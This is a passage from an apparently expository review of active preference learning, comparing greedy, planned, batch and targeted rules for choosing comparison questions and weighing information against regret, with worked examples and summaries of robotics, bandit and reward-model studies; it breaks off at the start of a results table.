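The researchers tested all three rules on a map of 10,000 foods, built from about 960,000 judgments of which foods are alike. They placed simulated people at random points on a four-dimensional version of the map and asked each one 80 questions. EPMV and MCMV were about as accurate as information gain. All three located the person's point and reproduced their ranking of foods more accurately than random questions did. The order of the methods stayed the same when the simulated people's answers followed a different noise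 model from the one the system assumed.

Random questions in turn beat two older methods that chose their questions actively but ignored noise when choosing them. Unlike the older methods, the system that asked random questions used the full posterior to estimate the person's taste, so in this test interpreting the answers well mattered more than choosing the questions cleverly.

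## Why not plan the whole sequence of questions?

A system that uses information gain picks the most informative question, gets the answer, and then picks the next one. Computer scientists call this rule *greedy* because it takes the largest immediate gain without considering later questions. A system could instead plan ahead, judging a first question partly by what it could ask after each possible answer. Planning can extract more information from the same number of questions, but the computation grows very quickly with the number of questions planned.

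### When the most informative question is the wrong start

Suppose a system is learning how someone likes their soup. The person either likes or dislikes extra salt, extra chilli and extra cream, feels equally strongly about all three, and always answers consistently. The system starts with a probability of 0.6 that they like the salt, 0.6 that they like the chilli and 7/24 (about 0.29) that they like the cream, and it treats the three tastes as independent. The kitchen can serve only three pairs:

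1. plain soup, or soup with extra salt;
2. plain soup, or soup with extra chilli;
3. plain soup, or soup with extra salt, chilli and cream.

In the third pair, the person prefers the soup with everything if they like at least two of the three additions. There is a 0.36 chance that they like both salt and chilli, and a 0.48 × 7/24 = 0.14 chance that they like just one of those and also the cream, so the chance that they prefer the soup with everything is exactly one half.

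The answers contain no noise, so the information gain from a question equals the uncertainty about its answer. This is 1 bit for question 3 and 0.97 bits for each of the others, so a greedy rule starts with question 3. But the answer to question 3 also gives information about the answers to the other two. Someone who chooses the soup with everything likes salt with probability 0.86, so asking about salt next provides less information than it would have at the start.

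| Order | First answer | Second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: question 3, then 1 | 1.00 bits | 0.75 bits | 1.75 bits |
| Planned: question 1, then 2 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 1.94 bits |

After a third question, both orders give 2.36 bits, because each then includes every question on the menu. The greedy order gives less information only if the person stops after two questions.

### How fast the plans multiply

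A full plan is a tree with one first question, a second question for each of the two possible answers, four third questions, and so on. A plan for *n* questions therefore has $2^n - 1$ places to fill, and if *Q* pairs are available, there are $Q^{2^n-1}$ ways to fill them. Three options form three pairs, which gives 27 plans for two questions, 2,187 for three and about 600 trillion for five. Fifty paintings form 1,225 pairs, which gives 1.8 billion plans for just two questions.

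A planner can avoid listing every tree by working backwards. For each possible set of results, it finds the best last question, then the best question before that, and so on to the start. In the running example with a separate record for each pair, only the tallies of wins matter, not the order of the answers. Thirty more answers could produce 324,632 sets of tallies, which an ordinary computer can handle, so the system doesn't need to be greedy with three options. But with fifty paintings, five answers could produce about 700 trillion sets.

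### Is planning NP-hard?

Bıyık and colleagues justified their greedy rule by stating that finding the most informative sequence of questions is NP-hard. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as timetabling and packing, whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

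Three later papers repeat the claim: *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), a study of exoskeletons; *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), on robots that learn from several people; and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024). None of the four papers proves it. All four cite a 2012 paper by Nir Ailon on ranking from pairwise preferences, and all four have Bıyık and Sadigh among their authors, so the repetition adds no independent support.

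The NP-hard problem in Ailon's setting is a different one, finding the ranking that contradicts as few of the answers as possible. When preferences run in a circle, as with the three pizzas, every ranking contradicts at least one answer, and fifty options have about $3 \times 10^{64}$ rankings. This problem is hard even for a system that already has the answer for every pair, so its hardness doesn't show that choosing which pairs to ask about is hard. Ailon's main result is a method for choosing comparisons, which Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, describe as adaptive and computationally efficient. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to the number of options rather than to its square.

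A better argument comes from an older result about decision trees. Hyafil and Rivest (1976) proved that, given a set of objects and a fixed list of yes-or-no tests, it is NP-hard to find the tree that identifies an unknown object from the set in the fewest tests on average. Their proof starts from another hard problem, which is to decide whether some of the triples in a given list together contain every item exactly once. They translate the triples into tests so that a short enough tree exists only if the answer is yes.

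Every decision-tree problem can be written as a preference-learning problem. Each object becomes a candidate reward function, and each test becomes a permitted pair of options that appear in no other pair. If an object passes the test, its reward function gives 1 to the first option and 0 to the second. If it fails, the values are swapped. A perfectly consistent person's choices then match the test results. A fast planner for preference questions would therefore also solve every decision-tree problem quickly, so planning the questions is NP-hard too.

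The robotics papers have a slightly different aim, which is to get the most information from a fixed number of questions. This is no easier, because a planner that could do it would also determine whether a given number of questions is enough to identify every candidate, a problem that Laber and Nogueira proved NP-hard in 2004.

So the claim is correct but narrower than it seems, and the citation does not support it. The proof requires both a fixed pool of pairs and candidates whose answers can follow any pattern. If rewards are weighted sums of a few features, many patterns are impossible, and the proof does not show that those cases are hard. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, and the running example shows that small cases can be easy.

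### What limits the loss from being greedy

The greedy rule still obtained 90% of the best possible information about the soup. There is a general reason why it tends to do well, which is that answers overlap. Write *F*(*S*) for the expected information from a fixed list of questions *S*. This function is *submodular* if a question never adds more to a longer list than to a shorter one that the longer list contains:

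$$F(A \cup \{q\}) - F(A) \;\geq\; F(B \cup \{q\}) - F(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B$$

Information gain has this property as long as the person's mistakes on different questions are independent. A 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher then limits the loss from choosing greedily. Suppose the best list has *k* questions. Adding all of them to the greedy list would raise its total to at least the best total, so at least one of them must close at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After *k* choices, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best total, a fraction that is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%. The greedy list's total is therefore at least 63% of the best total, and at least 75% when there are two questions.

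Bıyık and colleagues restate the guarantee in terms of length. A greedy sequence ln(1/ε) times as long as the best sequence obtains at least 1 − ε of the best sequence's information. A greedy rule would therefore need thirty questions to guarantee 95% of the information in the best ten, so this form of the guarantee is of little use when a person has agreed to answer only ten.

They also apply the theorem to a robot that sees each answer before it chooses the next question, where the proof no longer works. A plan that adapts to the answers needs a stronger property, *adaptive submodularity*, which Golovin and Krause defined in 2011. It requires that the expected gain from a question never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are, while ordinary submodularity requires only that the gain does not rise on average.

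The soup example has the weaker property but not the stronger one. Suppose the person has said they dislike extra salt. Question 3 is then worth 0.67 bits. If they then say they like chilli, their answer to question 3 depends entirely on the cream, and the question's value rises to 0.87 bits. If they say they dislike chilli, its value falls to zero. Its expected value across the two cases is 0.52 bits, which is below 0.67 as the weaker property requires, but the rise to 0.87 in the first case violates the stronger property.

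Myers and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2019 paper, acknowledge that greedy information gain is not guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the best adaptive plan and can do much worse in pathological cases. This contradicts the earlier theorem as it applies to a robot that adapts its questions.

Volume removal satisfies adaptive submodularity, so it has the guarantee that information gain lacks. But the guarantee applies only to the volume removed, and a greedy rule can score highly on that measure by asking about identical options, without learning anything about the person's preferences.

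In experiments by Myers and colleagues, information gain did better than volume removal, even though only volume removal has the guarantee. They simulated 75 pairs of experts with different preferences, each of whom ranked six attempts at a time in a game about landing a spacecraft. Information gain needed about 35% fewer questions than random selection, and about 60% fewer than volume removal, to reach the same final accuracy in predicting rankings. In a study of the same game with 24 people, nine or ten questions chosen by information gain gave the same accuracy as 15 random ones. Nobody computed the best plan, so these results do not show how close the greedy rule came to it.

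### When greedy is the best plan

In one setting, a greedy rule is optimal for any number of questions. Pallone and colleagues assume that a person's taste is a set of weights on features, so every question has a correct answer, namely the option with the highest weighted sum. The person sometimes gives a wrong answer, but the chance of a slip is the same for every question. Suppose that it is 10% for each pair. If the system thinks that the first option is correct with probability *u*, the gain from asking is

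$$I = h\big(0.9u + 0.1(1-u)\big) - h(0.1)$$

where *h* is the entropy of a two-way answer. The gain is highest at *u* = 1/2, where it is 0.53 bits, whatever the person has said before. No question can ever provide more than that, so no plan of *K* questions can obtain more than 0.53*K* bits. If the system can always construct a pair that splits its posterior in half, a greedy rule gains 0.53 bits every time and reaches this limit. Pallone and colleagues call the rule *entropy pursuit*.

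In the soup example, planning helps because the kitchen cannot make new pairs. After question 3, neither remaining question splits the possibilities evenly. The NP-hardness argument also depends on a fixed pool.

When the set of options is finite, an exact half-and-half split may not exist. The information lost provably grows roughly with the square of the distance from an even split. If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, a 60–40 split loses 0.02 bits per question and an 80–20 split loses 0.17. A greedy rule should therefore come close to the optimum when the pool of options is large and varied.

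The assumption about mistakes is harder to satisfy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the theorem does not cover people who answer as the model predicts. For them, the gain from a question depends on more than how evenly it splits the posterior. If mistakes were equally likely on every question, a choice between robot speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would be an ideal question, because people could tell those speeds apart as easily as 0 and 10.

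Since low entropy does not guarantee accurate predictions, Pallone and colleagues also compared entropy pursuit with a rule that greedily minimises the chance of mispredicting the person's choices. In simulations, the two performed similarly on both entropy and misprediction, and entropy pursuit needed far less computation.

### Asking in batches

Even a greedy rule can be slow, because the person must wait after every answer while the system updates its posterior and searches for the next question. Participants in an earlier robotics study complained about this wait. A system can instead choose several questions at once, which shortens the wait and lets several people answer in parallel. But it must then choose the later questions in each batch without knowing the earlier answers, so it usually needs more questions in total.

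The ten questions with the highest individual gains often make a poor batch, because many of them are nearly the same question. Checking every possible batch of ten from a shortlist of 200 would mean evaluating about $2.25 \times 10^{16}$ sets. Biyik and colleagues replace that search with a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two questions with information gains $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a similarity *S* between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing them together is proportional to

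$$(q_1 q_2)^2\,(1 - S^2)$$

A pair of unrelated questions keeps its full score, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 keeps 19%, and a pair of identical questions scores zero. For a larger batch, the score is the determinant of the matrix with entries $q_i S_{ij} q_j$. Finding the batch with the highest score is also NP-hard, so the method still builds the batch greedily, one question at a time.

The researchers tested six ways of choosing batches on five simulated robot tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task and perfectly consistent answers. The determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks. On the fifth, a lunar lander, a simpler method learned fastest by repeatedly finding the two most similar questions on the shortlist and dropping the less informative one. Taking the ten most informative questions ranked last overall.

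The batch methods took about three to four seconds to choose each question, while a method that chose one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely even, because the batch methods searched a ready-made set of 500,000 questions and the other method searched the whole space of possible movements. That wider search worked badly on two tasks, so the batch methods learned more on those tasks even though they used the answers less often. With the same ready-made set, choosing one question at a time should make better use of each answer, but the system would have to recalculate the gain for all 500,000 questions every time.

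### Choosing every question in advance

The extreme case is a single batch that contains every question. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, use *optimal design*, a statistical method for planning experiments before collecting any data. They assume that an option's reward is a weighted sum of *d* features. For pair *i*, let $z_i$ be the list of differences between the two options' features, and let $\pi_i$ be the share of all questions that go to that pair. The method chooses the shares that maximise

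$$\log \det \Big( \sum_i \pi_i\, z_i z_i^{\top} \Big)$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. Maximising the determinant is easy because any local maximum is also the global one, and the system chooses only proportions rather than a branching plan. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same proportions minimise the largest uncertainty about any pair in the pool. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to questions in which people rank several options.

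The design never needs more than *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different questions, however large the pool. With 36 features, that is 666. It also picks out rare but important questions. Suppose that 1,999 of 2,000 pairs test the same difference, and only the last pair tests another feature. Random selection would pick that pair once in 2,000 questions on average, while the optimal design would use it half the time. The squared error for the worst pair therefore shrinks in proportion to $d^2/n$ after *n* answers, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the size of the pool.

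For the three options in the running example, with a separate reward for each, the design divides the questions equally among the pairs. Of 42 questions, 14 would compare B with C, instead of two. Another 14 would compare A with C, even if A won every time, because a fixed design cannot react to answers. The design also treats every answer as equally informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer's information about the difference in reward is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an even pair but only 0.09 for A and C if A wins 90% of the time. The researchers assume that rewards stay within a fixed range, so this mismatch worsens their guarantee by only a constant factor. They also tried a more adaptive design and found no improvement for pairs.

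The main experiments used 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets of chatbot answers and simulated the rankings with a model fitted to the real ones. On the Nectar dataset, with five answers per question, the design needed 150 rankings to match its closest rival's lowest error, which took 500. On a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with two answers per question, it needed 300 comparisons instead of 1,000. Information gain was not among the rivals, which included random selection and a method that greedily reduces the largest error. The simulated people also followed exactly the model that the system assumed, so the savings could be smaller with real annotators.

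## When does learning fastest conflict with showing good options?

The three families of rules choose different pairs in the running example. The table shows each pair's regret and how much information the person's answer would provide, assuming the system keeps a separate record for every pair.

| Pair | Regret | Bits about all the preferences | Bits about whether A is best | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
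| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 | D-TS (69%) |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.016 | RUCB (50%), D-TS (24%) |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.031 | almost 0 | none |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.158 | 0 | information gain, RUCB (50%), D-TS (5%) |

By the measure in the third column, showing B with C instead of A with B gives five times as much information but also five times as much regret.

The fourth column measures only information about whether A is the Condorcet winner. The probability of that is now 81%. It would rise to 86% if A won another comparison with B and fall to 74% if A lost, so the comparison gives 0.016 bits on average. Comparing B with C gives no information about this, because A's status depends only on A's own matches. For this target, comparing A with B is more informative than comparing B with C and also shows better options, so much of the dispute between the rules is about what to learn. The remaining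 conflict is between comparing A with B, which gives information but includes an option that is probably worse than A, and pairing A with itself, which avoids the worse option but gives no information.

(Under the Bradley–Terry model, B with C does provide some information about A, since a win over C raises the estimate of B's reward. By a rough calculation it is about half as much as A with B provides.)

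### Questions that could change the recommendation

If the system will recommend one option at the end, an answer is useful only if it could change which option that is. The *expected value of information* is the expected reward of the best recommendation after the answer, minus the expected reward of the best recommendation now:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_x \mathbb{E}[r_x \mid y]\Big] - \max_x \mathbb{E}[r_x]$$

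In the running example this is zero for every question. A leads B by 12 wins to 8, so one more win for B would not change the recommendation. B would need five wins in a row to overtake A, and a rule that looks only one answer ahead assigns no value to the first of them. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, point out that the *knowledge gradient*, a rule of this kind for ordinary bandits, can keep choosing an inferior option forever.

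The formula is also slow to compute, because the system has to search for the best recommendation after every possible answer to every possible question. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, replace it with the expected utility of the best option on show:

$$\mathrm{qEUBO}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(r_1, \ldots, r_q)\big]$$

Here *q* is the number of options in the question. They prove that if the person never makes a mistake, any question that maximises this score also has the highest value of information. For pairs, the argument starts with any question and the option the system would recommend after each of its two answers. If the person is asked to choose between those two recommendations instead, the person always picks the better one. The new question is therefore at least as valuable as the old one, and its value comes from the expected reward of the better option. In 2010,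 Viappiani and Boutilier derived a similar link between the best set of options to recommend and the best set to ask about, but their questions differ from qEUBO's when answers contain noise.

In the running example, with the Bradley–Terry model, qEUBO chooses A with B. Relative to A's expected reward, the scores are about 0.03 for A with B, almost zero for A with C, zero for A with A and about −0.5 for B with C. The system would gain that 0.03 if the next answer were certain to be correct. qEUBO treats the answer as reliable, so it avoids the run of zeros that stalls the exact calculation.

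Weak regret counts only the better of the two options shown. If regret is measured in units of reward, maximising qEUBO is therefore the same as minimising the expected weak regret of the next question. So for a perfectly consistent person who can ignore the worse option, the best single question for learning what to recommend is also the best one to show. Learning and showing good options conflict again when both options count towards regret or when the system plans beyond the next question.

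The guarantee is weaker when answers are noisy. For pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected reward after qEUBO's question is at most 0.28 units below what the best question would achieve with a perfectly consistent person. In the running example the best question could gain only 0.03, so even a question that gained nothing would meet this guarantee.

With simulated answers and moderate noise, qEUBO found better options within 150 questions than the other methods did on all but one of the test problems. One of those methods chose questions by how much information they would give about which option is best. Astudillo and colleagues note that this information is hard to compute and that a poor approximation can hurt performance, so the approximation may partly explain why this method did worse. Another method, batch expected improvement, considers only how much the options might exceed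 the best current estimate. It did well early but then fell behind, and on some problems its simple regret never approaches zero.

### Hypotheses with different best options

Robots learn rewards over trajectories, and many different rewards lead to the same best trajectory. If the fastest safe route is best whether a person's weight on speed is 2 or 3, the robot doesn't need to know which weight is right. A robot that chooses questions by plain information gain may still ask questions to find out.

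Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed *maximum-regret* queries in 2020 to avoid this. The system looks for two plausible hypotheses, *w* and *w′*, such that acting on one when the other is true would be costly, and shows the person the best trajectory under each. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the rule as

$$\max_{w,\,w'} \; P(w)\,P(w')\Big[R_w(\xi_w) - R_w(\xi_{w'}) + R_{w'}(\xi_{w'}) - R_{w'}(\xi_w)\Big]$$

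where $\xi_w$ is the best trajectory under hypothesis *w*. The first two terms are the loss from acting on *w′* if *w* is true, and the last two are the loss from the opposite mistake. If the hypotheses share a best trajectory, both losses are zero. In the running example, one hypothesis might rank B above C and another C above B, but as long as A is first in both, the rule has no reason to ask about them.

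According to Ellis and colleagues, this rule finds the best trajectory faster than information gain does. However, it only works if the system can compute the best trajectory for any reward it considers, which is hard for many robots.

### Choosing what to get right

Sometimes the goal is neither the full set of weights nor the single best option. Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function *f*(*w*, *w′*) that measures how closely two reward functions agree in whatever respect matters. The system then asks the question after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most:

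$$\arg\max_Q \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(q \mid Q, w')\,f(w, w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(q \mid Q, w'')\big]}$$

For each possible answer *q*, the numerator gives more weight to pairs of hypotheses that both predicted it. All the averages use the current posterior, so the system can reuse one set of samples for every candidate question. If *f* is the logarithm of the posterior probability of *w* after the answer, the rule reduces to plain information gain.

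Suppose that in the running example *f* is 1 when two draws agree on whether A is best and 0 otherwise. Two draws now agree 69.0% of the time. Comparing A with B would raise that to 69.7% on average. If each pair has a separate record, comparing B with C would not change it.

The researchers tested three versions of *f*: whether two rewards predict the same answers, whether they rank trajectories alike, and how far apart they are on EPIC, a distance that ignores differences with no effect on the best behaviour. In two tests, the system learned in one setting and was used in another. It asked about a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient to learn a reward for a different arm, the Jaco, and about writing in a Reddit forum for veterinary questions to learn to judge writing in one on philosophy. With simulated answers, the new rules beat information gain in both tests and in a third, artificial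 one with 15 features.

Part of that lead comes from extra knowledge, since the new rules used examples from the setting where the reward would be applied, while information gain considered only the setting where the questions came from. The result supports targeting when the designer knows where the reward will be used. Matching *f* to the measure of success did not always help. On the Reddit task, the version built to predict answers matched rankings better than the version built for rankings. The paper suggests that choosing one question at a time may be the cause.

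A narrower target is a single number. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, want to know how often clinicians would prefer the outcome of one treatment to that of another. Call this probability Ψ. If *y* is the answer to a candidate question and *h* the entropy of a two-way answer, the targeted gain is

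$$I(\Psi; y) = h\big(P(y)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\Psi\big[h\big(P(y \mid \Psi)\big)\big]$$

This has the same form as ordinary information gain, but the second term conditions on Ψ instead of all the preferences. The method averages the gain over the patients for whom someone must choose a treatment.

The paper constructs a case in which one of the two gains is positive and the other is zero. A treatment always improves mobility. Half the time it also improves pain relief, and half the time it worsens pain relief by the same amount. The system does not yet know how clinicians weigh either outcome. A question about pain relief alone would reveal something about the weight clinicians give it, so its plain information gain is positive. But a higher weight makes the treatment look better in half of the cases and worse in the other half, and these effects cancel in the average, so the answer provides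 no information about Ψ.

The main test used data on Parkinson's disease to compare levodopa with dopamine agonists, two standard treatments, on 13 outcomes such as tremor, mood and hallucinations. The 2,000 patients were simulated so that the true effect was known, and a simulated clinician answered the questions. The figures below are mean squared errors in the estimated effect after 80 comparisons, in thousandths, averaged over 15 runs. EPIG is a rule that chooses questions by how much they should reveal about the answers to particular future questions, which here compare an outcome under one treatment with an outcome under the other.

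| Size of treatment effect | Random | Information gain (BALD) | EPIG | Targeted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

When the two treatments lead to almost the same outcomes, targeting brings no benefit. With larger effects it helps a lot, although EPIG did nearly as well by 150 comparisons. With a mild effect, all three active rules predicted the clinician's answers to new questions almost equally well, with accuracies within about 0.01 of one another from 80 comparisons on, so a test of general predictive accuracy would not have shown the benefit of targeting. The simulated clinician was a single consistent "average" judge, and Giordani and colleagues leave disagreement between real clinicians to later work.

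### Getting every pair the right way round

A reward model has to tell a mediocre answer from a bad one, so comparing B with C is useful for training it. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to correctly predict the preferred option in every pair from a given pool. They argue that reducing uncertainty everywhere is wasteful even for this broad goal, because a rough estimate is enough when one option is far better than the other.

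They write each pair as a list *z* of differences in features, so that $z^\top\theta$ is the true difference in reward. The difficulty of a problem is then

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top \theta)^2}$$

Here λ is the share of questions given to each pair, and *H*(λ) is the average information per question about the weights. The numerator is the squared uncertainty that remains about a pair, and the denominator is the square of the difference the system has to detect. Classical designs, such as the one Mukherjee and colleagues used, are based only on the uncertainty. Dividing by the squared difference makes the result *instance-dependent*, meaning that the number of questions depends on how close the choices in this pool are.

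Zhao and Jun prove that the leading term in the number of answers their first method needs is proportional to ρ*, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method with the same reliability on every problem can improve on that term by more than a constant factor. This factor depends on the largest difference in reward, and is about 3 if that difference is 3 and about 50 if it is 6.

The full guarantee also contains other, very large terms. Before adapting, the method runs a warm-up whose length is set by a formula in the paper. For 100 pairs with 15 features and 95% confidence, the warm-up takes at least four million answers. In a synthetic test with the same number of pairs and features, the researchers used a practical version with 75 warm-up answers, so the theorem does not cover the method they tested.

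Their second method is simpler. It asks about the pair with the highest value of

$$D_t(z) - |z^\top \hat\theta_t|$$

where $D_t(z)$ is half the width of the confidence interval for the difference in reward and $\hat\theta_t$ is the current estimate of the weights. The score is the distance the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. With RUCB's intervals as a stand-in, A with B scores 0.21 in the running example, B with C scores 0.98 and A with C scores −0.09. The rule asks about B and C, as information gain does. But it has finished with A and C, whereas information gain still rates that pair about as highly as A with B.

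In one theoretical example, the greedy rule needs far fewer questions than a rule that asks wherever uncertainty is greatest. Suppose *d* pairs of options each test a different feature, and the difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. The uncertainty rule spreads its questions almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$. The greedy rule stops asking about the easy pairs early, so its total grows as $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 2,000 and 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

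Asking only about close calls doesn't solve the problem either. In the synthetic test, a rule that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated difference did much worse than every other method, including random selection. It kept choosing the same 40 hard pairs, which all tested nearly the same thing, so the rest of the weights stayed uncertain. On a public set of human judgments of chatbot answers, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives, which did not include RUCB, Thompson sampling or mutual information.

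### Weighing information against regret

A better target does not settle whether to show A with B or A with A. *Information-directed sampling*, the method of Russo and Van Roy, puts both considerations into one score. It chooses the probabilities π with which to take each action so as to minimise

$$\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

where Δ(π) is the expected regret of the next action and *g*(π) is the expected information about which action is best. An action with high regret is acceptable only if it reveals a lot about the best choice.

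The rule was designed for ordinary bandits, but it applies easily to A and B in the running example if we leave out C, which is unlikely to be the best option. The regrets must now be averaged over the posterior, since the system does not know the true values. Showing A with A has an expected regret of 0.011, because B may be the better option. Showing A with B has an expected regret of 0.057 and provides 0.016 bits of information.

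| Rule | A and A | A and B | B and B | Expected regret | Bits | Regret² ÷ bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-TS | 65% | 31% | 4% | 0.029 | 0.0048 | 0.17 |
| Information-directed sampling | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.022 | 0.0039 | 0.13 |

Information-directed sampling never shows B with B, which has the highest regret of the three pairs and provides no information. It shows A with B a quarter of the time, and that share falls as the evidence for A grows. If the ratio used regret instead of squared regret, showing A with B every time would give the best ratio, however small the remaining doubt.

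The ratio leads to a limit on total regret. If it never exceeds some number Γ, the regret at each step is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma g_t}$. The information gained over all *T* steps cannot exceed the initial entropy *H* of the best action, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \leq \sqrt{\Gamma\, H\, T}$$

Information-directed sampling chooses π from a set that includes Thompson sampling, so its ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's, and any bound proved for Thompson sampling in this way also holds for it. A lower ratio at each step does not guarantee lower total regret, but information-directed sampling beat both Thompson sampling and upper-confidence methods in simulations of three standard bandit problems.

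Russo and Van Roy identify three kinds of information that other rules handle badly. *Indirect* information is about options other than the one shown. *Cumulating* information, such as the first of the five wins that B needs, is useful only when combined with later answers. *Irrelevant* information, such as the answer about B and C when A is the clear favourite, doesn't help decide what to choose.

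The choice of method can matter most when information is indirect, because Thompson sampling only picks actions that might be the best. Suppose a canteen has 64 soups and a customer likes exactly one of them. Each day it can serve one soup, or a tasting plate that is never a satisfying meal but shows whether the favourite is among the soups on it. Thompson sampling never serves the plate, so the customer gets an average of 31.5 bad meals before the right one. Information-directed sampling serves four plates, each of which halves the number of possible favourites, and then tries the last four soups one at a time, for an average of 5.5 bad meals including the plates.

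Estimating the information about the best action takes a lot of computation when there are many actions. Russo and Van Roy present the method as a principle that needs a separate practical algorithm for each type of problem.

### Why low regret slows the search for the best option

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) examines how cumulative regret is linked to simple regret. Cumulative regret matters in a trial on severely ill patients, while simple regret matters when a company tests several face creams and will sell only one.

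Low cumulative regret does guarantee something about the final recommendation. If the system recommends an option at random, in proportion to how often it has used each one, the expected simple regret after *n* rounds is exactly the expected cumulative regret divided by *n*. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that the better a rule's guarantee on cumulative regret, the worse its simple regret must be in some cases. If a rule keeps cumulative regret within a constant multiple of ε(*n*) on every problem, then for any set of three or more slot machines with different chances of paying out, all below 1, there is some order of the machines in which

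$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \geq \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the best two machines and *D* is a constant that depends on the machines. The reason is that if the best machine happens to pay nothing at first, it looks poor and a rule with low regret soon stops playing it. The chance of such a streak shrinks exponentially with the number of plays, but the rule plays the machine only a few times.

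The best rules for cumulative regret have ε(*n*) = ln *n*, so their simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of *n*. Playing every machine equally often makes it shrink exponentially. *Successive Rejects*, a method built for pure exploration, works in K − 1 phases and drops one option after each. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey of the field, its simple regret is of order

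$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,n}{H \ln K}\right), \qquad H = \sum_{i \neq *} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

for some constant *c*, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option *i* and the best.

These theorems are about machines that give rewards. The conflict is stronger in duels, because comparing A with itself provides no information, whereas playing the best machine again at least improves the estimate of its reward.

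However, the difference takes a long time to appear. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time. After *m* comparisons, the chance that B has won at least half of them is at most $0.96^{m/2}$. By question 1,000, RUCB has compared A with B about 350 times, and a system that divides its questions equally among the three pairs has compared them 333 times. Either way, the chance of recommending B is at most about one in a thousand. By question 10,000, RUCB has compared them only about 470 times, and equal division 3,333 times. The chance of recommending B is then at most about one in 15,000 with RUCB and less than one in $10^{29}$ with equal division.

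Bubeck and colleagues found, in theory and in simulations, that for small or moderate numbers of rounds, some rules designed for low cumulative regret also gave better final recommendations than rules whose simple regret shrinks exponentially. A rule that favours good options uses more of its early questions to distinguish between the best options, which are close in value. Someone who will answer thirty questions stops before dividing questions equally among the options would give better recommendations.

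## What do direct comparisons in ranking and robotics show?

The search-engine simulations that compared RUCB with Thompson sampling used far more comparisons than one person would answer. The driving and robot-arm studies with real people tested information gain only against volume removal. Several other experiments are closer to ordinary use, allowing between ten and a few hundred answers, and most of them compare information gain with random pairs or other rules.

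### Finding one good answer among a hundred

In *Interactive Text Ranking with Bayesian Optimisation*, Simpson, Gao and Gurevych (2019) used 2,808 questions from Stack Exchange forums about Apple products, cooking and travel. Each question had 100 candidate answers, including the one the asker had accepted. A pretrained model called COALA scored the candidates, and the system used those scores as its prior. It then asked a simulated person to compare ten pairs of answers to the same question.

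The simulated person preferred answers that shared more wording with the accepted one. Its choices followed a logistic curve and were right 83% of the time. The learner's model used a normal curve, which has almost the same shape, so the model closely matched how the simulated person chose.

One rule maximised information gain. Another was a hybrid that used a Thompson draw to choose the first answer, then picked the opponent that would make the comparison most informative. *Expected improvement* paired the current favourite *b* with the candidate *a* that had the highest value of

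$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, r_a - r_b)] = \sqrt{v}\,\big(z\,\Phi(z) + \phi(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here μ is an estimated reward, *v* is the variance of the difference between the two rewards, and φ is the normal density. An uncertain candidate can score higher than one with a better estimate. For example, a candidate whose estimate is 1 below the favourite's scores 0.40 if the standard deviation is 2, while one whose estimate is only 0.2 below scores 0.12 if the standard deviation is 0.5.

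The table shows how often the accepted answer came top after ten comparisons.

| Rule | Apple | Cooking | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
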